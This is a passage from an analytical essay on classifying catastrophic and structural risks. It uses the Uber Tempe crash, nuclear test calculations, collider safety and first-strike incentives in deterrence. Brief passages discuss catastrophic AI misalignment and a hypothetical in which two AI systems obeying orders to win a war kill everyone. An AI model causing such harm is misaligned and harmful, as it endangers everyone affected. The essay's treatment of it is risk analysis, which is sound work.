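Volvo's braking would probably have made a much bigger difference. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and the car missed her in 17 of them. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

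The NTSB does not mention Uber's competitors or the chief executive's plans, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim about those pressures rests on earlier reporting. The omission doesn't disprove the claim, since the investigators were looking at safety management. The NTSB did record one decision with a commercial advantage. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car, which it told investigators allowed it to run more test cars.

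The board's three members unanimously found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

The investigators also considered this kind of inattention predictable. People are bad at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse as failures become rarer, which is called automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

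The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Supervisors rarely watched footage from the operator-facing cameras. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It trained operators to deal with pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for such crossings.

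The remaining factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with a person inside. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Twenty months after the crash, other developers could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

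IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* had already reported failures by the operator, the company and the authorities, based on documents the NTSB released before its final ruling.

### Who faced prosecution

Polk (2019), a county attorney in Arizona, announced in a letter of 4 March that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She had taken over the decision because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The letter came eight months before the NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the main cause, so the decision could not have rested on that finding, as Fox News later implied it had.

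Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, completing the probation could reduce her conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour. The same article notes that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez's lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame, and that she had been looking at the company's messaging app for employees while the television show was only playing on another phone.

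The criminal courts punished only the most immediate of the causes that the NTSB listed. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a defined offence, which is easier to do for one person's carelessness than for a series of management decisions. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), however, quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

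### Five ways to attribute a cause

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Vasquez's inattention and Herzberg's decision to cross there both pass this test, and switching off Volvo's automatic braking probably does too.

It is harder to judge whether Arizona's lack of oversight contributed to the death. In July 2018, Pennsylvania issued guidance that asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either a second operator or one operator with enhanced training. A similar rule in Arizona might have saved Herzberg. But Uber might also have met it by giving more training to a single operator, and she might still have looked at her phone.

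The but-for test counts too many things as causes, because Herzberg would also have lived if nobody had founded Uber. It also fails to identify either cause when two causes are each sufficient, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

Courts narrow the list of causes by asking whether each was also a proximate cause, meaning one closely enough connected to the harm to justify liability. It need not be the last cause in time. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges largely use everyday ideas of causation to draw this line. People treat the oxygen in a burning room as a background condition and the dropped match as the cause, because the match is what is abnormal. They also tend to stop tracing causes back when they reach a free and informed act by someone who meant to do the harm.

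On Hart and Honoré's principles, Uber's earlier decisions can count as causes of Herzberg's death alongside Vasquez's inattention, because Vasquez did not intend to hit her. If Vasquez had deliberately aimed the car at Herzberg, that act would have displaced Uber's decisions as causes. Prosecutors chose not to charge the company, but this does not rule out its decisions as causes, since criminal liability also depends on other things, such as the defendant's state of mind.

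The psychologist James Reason, who was more interested in prevention, compared an organization's defences to slices of Swiss cheese and argued that accidents happen when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures by people on the spot, such as Vasquez's glance at her phone. Others are latent conditions that designers and managers created earlier. The NTSB's analysis similarly describes how Uber removed "layers of safety redundancy". By March 2018 Uber had removed the second operator and disabled Volvo's automatic braking, and almost nobody was checking the camera footage.

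How much an extra layer of protection helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If the software misses one hazard in 100 and the operator misses one in 100 of those, one hazard in 10,000 gets past both. Automation complacency links the two rates, because operators pay less attention as the software improves. If Uber improved the software so that it missed only one hazard in 1,000, and the operator consequently missed one in 10 of those, one in 10,000 would still get past both.

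The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that adding layers of protection always helps. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave people little time to recover. The system in Tempe recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the interference between the two radars shows how adding a safety device can create a new problem. But Perrow was mainly concerned with combinations of failures that nobody foresaw, and Uber knew about the radar interference and knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. It also changed its radar frequency after the crash and worked out with Volvo which braking system should take priority, so the accident was far from inevitable.

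Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Software, operators, managers and regulators each have to keep something within safe limits, which requires accurate information about it. An investigator using her approach looks for where control or information was missing.

The Tempe crash had several background causes. The system did not alert Vasquez, the car's operator, when it began to delay braking, and the alarm sounded only a fifth of a second before impact. Uber's managers had video of their operators but seldom looked at it. Arizona never received an application for the testing, so it had no occasion to ask why Uber had switched to one operator per car.

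Leveson's approach probably explains this crash best, because it shows why none of these people corrected the others' mistakes. It also helps identify specific repairs, such as the camera Uber later installed, which sounds a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. But the approach requires a lot of inside information and does not settle how much blame anyone deserves.

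### Changing one agent

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether the risk would remain if one agent behaved differently. For Vasquez, the answer depends on whether "the risk" means this death or the general danger of Uber's testing. If she had been watching the road, Herzberg would probably have lived. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe, and Vasquez was not the only one to use a phone at the wheel, so replacing her with another operator would have left the general danger almost unchanged. The test works well when, as here, many others could fill the person's position.

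It is harder to apply to Uber, which was also an agent and could greatly reduce the danger without its competitors doing the same. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, each car had two operators, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and drove no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. This suggests that the danger from Uber's cars came more from the company's own failings than from a structure that would have defeated any careful company. But Uber made these changes only after a death forced it to stop testing, and slower testing on a one-mile loop might have seemed likely to leave it too far behind its rivals.

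The answer changes again if the question is about all self-driving tests in Arizona. Uber's reforms did not apply to other developers, whereas the state could have set conditions for every company. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not specify how large an agent can be, so analysts who use their test need to name both the agent and the risk.

A common objection to structural explanations is that every cause has earlier causes, so a list of everything that contributed would not help anyone decide what to do. The disabled brakes can be traced back to managers, and from them to investors who wanted results. The design of the road also contributed. The central reservation beside the crash site had brick paving that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

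One workable rule is to go back only as far as causes that someone could change without too much expense or disruption, and whose removal would also prevent other crashes. The city, for example, replaced the brick paving with rocks that are difficult to walk on. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle administrators, but not to investors. This rule helps select remedies, but it does not measure how much each cause contributed. Competition between companies may matter a great deal even if no single official can do much about it. Hendrycks and co-authors instead stop at a fixed point, sorting catastrophic AI risks by four proximate causes, one of which covers failures of organizations.

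### Category or perspective

Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, say that structural risk is primarily a perspective rather than a category of its own. They use the Uber crash as an example of a harm that has structural causes and also counts as an accident. However, they repeat the story of the single disabled brake and mistake Herzberg for a passenger.

If structural risk is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, because an analyst can look for structural causes for any risk. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how important those causes are to a particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures. They accept that someone could still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague.

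One commenter objected to calling the crash an "accident" even in part, arguing that the engineers must have realized that disabling a brake would make the car less safe. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also rejected the word, saying the crash was predictable and avoidable. Clarke largely agreed with the commenter. He later wrote that harm can come from malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture of all three. People could label each case by the cause that mostly produced it, but he found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

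At least two of Clarke's causes were present in Tempe. Uber had given the duties of a safety manager to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, and it had an incentive to use one operator per car. There is no sign that anyone wanted to harm Herzberg. But "incompetence" is too mild a word for Vasquez's part, because Landsberg says she knew phones were forbidden while the car was moving.

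A commenter on the same post suggested using the law's finer scale, which runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to harm that nobody could have foreseen. Vasquez's conduct falls somewhere around negligence and recklessness on that scale. Prosecutors first accused her of negligent homicide, and she later admitted endangerment, which requires recklessness in Arizona.

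The perspective is more useful than the category for explaining a case like this one, because it lets an analyst consider both the software's failure and why Uber relied on the software. People who compile statistics on AI incidents need categories, but they can put one incident in several.

### Below Bostrom's threshold

Bostrom's scheme has no type for the Tempe crash, because Uber's 40 test cars there could not have caused harm anywhere near his threshold of devastation. The scheme therefore leaves out most of the harms that a transport regulator deals with.

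It also leaves out evidence that could be relevant to larger dangers. Uber's tests imposed a risk on Herzberg and everyone else on the road, a small version of the risk externalities Bostrom includes under Type-2a. The Tempe investigators had data from the car timed to within hundredths of a second, and they could interview the operator and her supervisor. Uber could also stop testing for nine months, repair its system and resume. A civilization that had lost a seventh of its people would find that much harder, so people have to learn about such risks largely from smaller failures.

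## Trinity, Castle Bravo and the strangelet scenario: hidden hazards compared with AI accidents

The physicists who prepared Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, had no smaller nuclear explosion to learn from, so they had to rule out by calculation that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nine years later, the American designers of the Castle Bravo bomb got a different calculation badly wrong. Bostrom uses both cases to explain the Type-0 vulnerability, his category for a technology whose hidden hazard devastates civilization by bad luck. Of his categories, this is the closest to the triad's accident category, but it covers far fewer cases.

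### Two nuclear tests

In 1942, as Bostrom recounts, the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion would create conditions similar to those in the centre of the Sun, and worried that it could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to design the bomb, told his superior and ordered further calculations. These indicated that the air would not ignite, and the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 confirmed this. By then the worry had become a joke. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Enrico Fermi took bets from his colleagues on whether the test would wipe out all life on Earth.

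Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report of August 1946, a year after the test. They asked whether a mass of very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. Most of the gain would come from collisions between nitrogen nuclei, and most of the loss from radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. When they did not know a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of less than three at the most extreme temperatures. A bomb would have had to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material to heat enough air that far, even if all the energy went into the air, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

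Bostrom quotes the report's closing lines, which recommend further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundation". Later work was reassuring. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, calculated that igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the Earth's oceans contain.

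The other test, Castle Bravo, was held at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers' best estimate of the yield was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The fuel was a lithium compound, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* states that 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would not contribute to the explosion. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, which produced more fusion fuel and contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure to ban nuclear tests.

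The designers had allowed for uncertainty only in the reactions they had included. Widening the range slightly would not have helped much, because they had left out the largest source of energy.

Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the mistake was in the Bravo calculation and not in the one about igniting the atmosphere. He imagines an alternative history, "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion could ignite the air and physicists could overlook this as easily as they overlooked the lithium-7. In that history, all life on land would have ended in 1945. In the real calculations, Konopinski and his co-authors deliberately overestimated the danger, while the Bravo designers wanted an accurate prediction. An error of Bravo's size could have wiped out the narrowest safety margin in the 1946 report, but no bomb of the time could have heated enough air to reach the conditions where the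 margin was that narrow.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such mistakes imply for very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report can estimate only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Readers want to know P(X), which also includes the possibility that the argument is flawed:

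P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, with a chance of one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

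A much lower probability in the report would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions an Oxford talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had studied collider safety, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Replacing one in a billion with 10^−40 in the example lowers the total by only about 0.1 per cent.

One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They accept that the hard sciences may do better, but point out that many flawed papers are never retracted.

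"Probing the Improbable" divides flaws in risk assessments into errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Castle Bravo was a model error, since the designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a theory error, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside.

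Ord and colleagues argue that the formula gives no reason to forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, although nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping one won't destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to a catastrophe, so keeping hold of it seems just as likely to cause one, and the risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. If the method had only a 10 per cent chance of being right, the risk in the example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

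A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a good way to estimate P(X|not A). A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a flaw in a proof of safety does not show that there is danger.

### The safety of particle colliders

Colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Critics have worried that this could create a black hole that swallows the Earth, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light, or the strange matter in Bostrom's example. Strange matter contains a third type of quark in addition to the two in ordinary matter. It could destroy the planet only if it were more stable than ordinary matter, a collider produced a negatively charged clump of it, called a strangelet, and the strangelet reacted with atomic nuclei readily enough to grow.

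Physicists' models differ widely on these properties, so safety reviewers looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than any collider can reach. But strangelets from such impacts would move fast and be much less likely to react than slow ones from a head-on collision in a collider. In 1999 the physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow down any resulting strangelets, new stars would absorb them, and astronomers would see the effects in the number of exploding stars. They calculated from this that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York, had a risk below two in a billion per year.

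Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the risk it was supposed to establish.

The safety argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that even if such disasters were common, any observers would still be on a planet that had survived. The survival of the Earth and Moon is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect, partly by using estimates of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original estimate. This supports Ord and colleagues on how easily experts miss a flaw, but it is also a reason not to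 set P(X|not A) too high.

One remedy is to use several independent arguments. Giddings and Mangano did this in a 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once. Any that lasted should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have trapped those made by cosmic rays and, if they were dangerous, would already be gone. And if black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. But the arguments share some physics, so the real gain is probably smaller.

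Ord and colleagues thought even this did not settle the matter. They supposed society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative. Critics of the LHC had no firm basis for a higher figure either, so the calculation is more useful as an argument for further checking than as an estimate of the danger.

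### Would coordinated actors have gone ahead?

Bostrom's condition for a Type-0 vulnerability is that well-coordinated actors would still have gone ahead, wrongly expecting the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. It is unclear whether his own example, "Castle Bravissimo", meets this condition.

Suppose the bomb's designers had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and knew it would take another ten years of study to settle the question. Bostrom assumes they would have wanted all of humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler might carry on, and might have tested the bomb to keep Germany from being the only country with one. If the atmosphere had then ignited, nobody would have intended it, but rivalry would have been part of the cause. Bostrom classes this version as Type-2a and treats the danger to everyone else as a risk externality. If the designers had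 instead overlooked the hazard completely, and would have run the test even without a rival, the same explosion would be Type-0.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to say what coordination would have changed. According to Inside Science, Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, and Germany surrendered two months before Trinity. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later recalled that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a "glowing star", and Bostrom suggests that this may have made him less keen on the project. The Americans might therefore have taken the risk out of fear of a rival who was less willing to take it.

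Bostrom offers the strangelet scenario as a cleaner example, because no enemy was racing to build a collider and physicists thought the danger negligible. He admits in a note that even this case involves some coordination problems. The people who allocate research money may care more about satisfying scientific curiosity, and less about safety, than the public who provide it. Countries also compete for prestige. Both could lead governments to build more colliders than a well-coordinated public would choose.

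Another note describes Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1 because it requires no ill-intentioned actors. In the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, Type-1 has a tiny *q*, the chance that any one person attacks, and a large *N*, the number of capable people. In Type-0, *q* is the chance that a responsible person uses the technology as intended, which is close to one, so a single user is enough to make disaster likely. Background checks and restricted access would achieve very little.

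Better scrutiny before the first use could help. Ord and colleagues suggest independently replicating the calculations and having a "red team" attack the safety argument. But Bostrom's definition assumes that the actors have already applied ordinary scrutiny and still missed the hazard.

### Misalignment and the accident category

The accident category that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described in Lawfare has neither Bostrom's damage threshold nor his coordination condition, so an event can belong in it whatever the developers would have done without competitors. If the category covered bombs, it would include Castle Bravo, although the damage was far too small for any of Bostrom's types. It would also include both versions of Castle Bravissimo, and the structural perspective would help explain why the designers in one version ignored a known risk.

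Catastrophic misalignment also counts as an accident in the triad, but it is less clear that it would be Type-0, because developers already know about the risk. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Such warnings do not rule out Type-0 by themselves. Teller also raised the danger of igniting the atmosphere well before Trinity. In Castle Bravissimo, the hidden part is the mistake in the argument that dismissed his worry. In the same way, a developer could warn about misalignment in general, study one particular system carefully, conclude that it was safe and be wrong. More depends on what the developer believes at launch and why it goes ahead. The table assumes that the system then devastates civilization:

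| What developers believe at launch | Why they go ahead | Vulnerable world scheme | The triad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is safe, because of an argument with an undiscovered flaw | They would do so with or without rivals | Type-0 | Accident |
| There is a 1 per cent chance of disaster | A rival would otherwise launch first | Type-2a | Accident with structural causes |
| There is a 1 per cent chance of disaster | They all agree that the benefits are worth it | Disputable | Accident |

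The last case is disputable because Bostrom does not say exactly who the key actors are. If only the developers count, they coordinated, went ahead and misjudged the costs, which resembles Type-0. If the public counts too, the developers imposed a risk that most people might have refused, which is closer to the risk externalities of Type-2a. Bostrom's note about collider funding describes a similar situation, but the developers' conflict of interest is much larger. A developer that has publicly called the danger serious would find the first case harder to claim, because it would need a very good argument that its own system is an exception.

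### Can a known side effect be an accident?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine learning researcher David Krueger argues that the word "accident" makes an obvious risk that people failed to take seriously sound unpredictable, and excuses those who should have known better. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people are willing to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. He regards most existential risk from AI as structural, like climate change, and his main objection is to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

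Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that when a company releases a product, "accident" seems to him to assign blame. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and people call them accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah said "structural" sounds much more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. He agreed that outside the context of products, "accident" can imply that no one is to blame. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that "accident" makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

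Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep a word for the case where an AI system kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on. He said newcomers often assume that warnings about AI must be about people who want this to happen. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes disagreed that people ordinarily use the word that way. He also noted that the official commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

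Shah and Byrnes make the stronger case about the word "accident". Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition depends on whether anyone intended the system's behaviour, so a failure can be an accident even if everyone saw it coming. Krueger's rule works better for harm from a system that does exactly what its designers wanted, such as the exhaust from a car engine, where "accident" would be misleading because nothing has malfunctioned. Krueger's concern about incentives also still applies, because an analyst who correctly labels a disaster an accident may still stop looking for its causes too soon.

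Byrnes agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse do not cover everything. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AI system ordered by its generals to win. Both systems follow their orders, and together they kill everyone. Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse. In the triad, its causes would be structural, and in Bostrom's scheme it would be a Type-2a vulnerability if the countries' situation gave them strong enough reasons to fight.

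## Railway mobilization in 1914 and the tracking of missile submarines: pressure to strike first

Two countries can have strong reasons to fight even if neither wants a war, because each may fear that the other will attack first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how technology can add to this fear by making it easier to destroy a rival's ability to hit back, and so does Bostrom. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the risk structural and introduce the idea of structure with the railways of 1914. Bostrom classes it as Type-2a and adds in a note that advances in AI, remote sensing, data processing and drones already threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals.

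### Railways and the outbreak of war

In 1914 the continental powers relied on reservists, who travelled to the frontier by train on timetables that staff officers had prepared long in advance. Zwetsloot and Dafoe summarize a prominent view that these interlocking schedules forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions. On this view, the railways contributed to a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The historian A. J. P. Taylor made a strong version of this argument in *War by Timetable* (1969).

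Several events in the last days of peace support the view that railway mobilization created pressure to strike first. Tsar Nicholas II wanted to mobilize only against Austria-Hungary, but his generals warned that a partial mobilization would disrupt a later general one if Germany joined in. He ordered general mobilization on 30 July. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks while Russia was still assembling its army, so each day of Russian preparation endangered the plan. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. That day Kaiser Wilhelm II, who briefly hoped that France would stay out, asked to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, answered that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men.

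Historians disagree about how much the timetables explain. Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991) that political leaders had not lost control to their generals and chose general mobilization even though they understood it would very probably mean war. Fritz Fischer had argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders were willing to risk a major war to expand their power. There is also doubt about how rigid the schedules were. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the German army's railway section, later wrote a book arguing that the trains could have taken much of the army east.

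David Stevenson pointed to a slower effect of the railways, the race to build military lines before the war. Russia was using French loans to build lines that would, within a few years, let it assemble its army faster. This gave German generals a reason to prefer war in 1914 to war in 1917, regardless of the mobilization timetables in July.

The railways probably made delay dangerous and helped a local war to spread, but they explain less well why governments accepted war. If Fischer was right, 1914 is also a poorer example of structural risk, because different leaders in Berlin could have made war much less likely.

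### Secure retaliation as a game

Nuclear strategists call the ability to hit back after a surprise attack a second-strike capability. Until both superpowers had one, around the mid-1960s, American war plans put much more emphasis on striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines helped provide this capability because an attacker could not expect to find them all. Bostrom notes that the alternatives had drawbacks, since keeping bombers constantly in the air was expensive and risked accidents, and putting enough missiles in hardened silos to guarantee one side's retaliation could threaten the other side's forces.

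His "safe first strike" scenario removes these protections by supposing that submarines are easy to track, nuclear weapons are fragile enough for one explosion to destroy others at a distance, and launches are so hard to detect that the victim cannot fire before the missiles land.

A simple game shows how this changes the incentives. Two states each choose whether to strike or wait, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and lower numbers are worse:

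| What happens | Payoff if retaliation is secure | Payoff if a first strike disarms the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| The state strikes and its rival waits | −90 | −10 |
| The state waits and its rival strikes | −100 | −100 |
| Both strike | −95 | −60 |

Let *s* be the probability that the rival strikes. Waiting has an expected payoff of −100*s*. With secure retaliation, striking has an expected payoff of −90(1 − *s*) − 95*s*, or −90 − 5*s*. Striking is therefore better only if 95*s* exceeds 90, which means the rival must be more than about 95 per cent likely to strike. If a first strike disarms the rival, the payoff from striking becomes −10(1 − *s*) − 60*s*, or −10 − 50*s*, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

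In both versions of the game, a state that is certain its rival will wait will also wait. The danger comes from doubt, which a false alarm can create. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its rival is about to strike. Its warning system sounds before 90 per cent of real attacks, but also on 2 per cent of occasions when no attack is coming. After an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 31 per cent. At that level, a government with secure retaliation should still wait, but one in the disarming version should strike.

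Harmless events have set off real alarms. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe an incident from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A bear set off an intruder alert at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and an airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for the start of a war. An officer realized the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

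Bostrom also imagines a world where a state could gain economically from a nuclear attack, for example because farmland had become much more valuable. If the −10 in the table became +10, striking would be better whatever the rival did, and even complete trust between the two states would not prevent an attack.

The pressure to strike first also depends on how likely the strike is to succeed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about the race to build advanced AI, gives a formula for the nuclear case. Ignoring the upfront cost of attacking, a strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds *D*(1 − π)/π, where *D* is the damage from a failed strike and π is the chance of success. The gain would have to exceed nine times the damage if the chance of success were 10 per cent, but only a ninth of the damage if it were 90 per cent.

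### Finding submarines

Submarines are detectable mainly by the sound they make. Passive sonar picks up that sound, and AI could help by separating a faint pattern from the noise of the sea. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how a navy might place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use algorithms to decide where to search next. *Transparent Oceans?* (ANU National Security College, 2020) warned in its subtitle that the task of countering new methods of detecting submarines "may be insuperable".

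The best recent assessments are much less alarming. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar could improve detection, and that the improvement was gradual. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better algorithms may not be enough to track submarines. Making a detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms, and submarines have become so quiet that passive sonar seems to work over shorter distances than before. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other. Searchers can use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes, but hull coatings absorb some of the sound, and the other side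 can use jamming and decoys. American submarines can also hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because a navy can install new sensors more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean.

Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution says in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) that physics limits the range, speed and amount of communication with underwater drones. Boeing's large underwater drone, the Orca, is about five years late. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now".

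Submarines are much easier to attack before they dive, so the number at sea matters more than the size of the fleet. Military Times' *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (2026) reports that the Navy wants better protection for its submarines in port and on the way to sea, including against drones, mines and anti-tank rockets. Ukraine claims to have damaged a Russian submarine in port with an underwater drone in 2025.

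Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each submarine at sea, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is then 90 per cent if one is at sea and about 35 per cent if ten are. Averaging each payoff for striking in the game over success and failure gives a threshold of about 33 per cent against one submarine and 78 per cent against ten. Assuming independence may overstate the defender's safety, because a single breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet.

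### Mobile launchers and China's arsenal

States can also hide missiles on land by moving them on trucks. Drones and satellites could watch the roads, and algorithms could combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow each truck. Horowitz points out that this would not be enough to destroy the missiles, because a truck may move again while the attacker passes on its position and sends a weapon. An attacker would have to track and hit many trucks at once while the defending army tried to hide them.

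Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 offers some evidence of how well mobile missiles survive in war. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports Israel's claims that it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. Israel had prepared for years and smuggled drones into Iran. The campaign shows that modern forces can suppress mobile missiles, but on Israel's own figures two-thirds of the launchers survived, which would be far too many for an attacker who feared nuclear retaliation.

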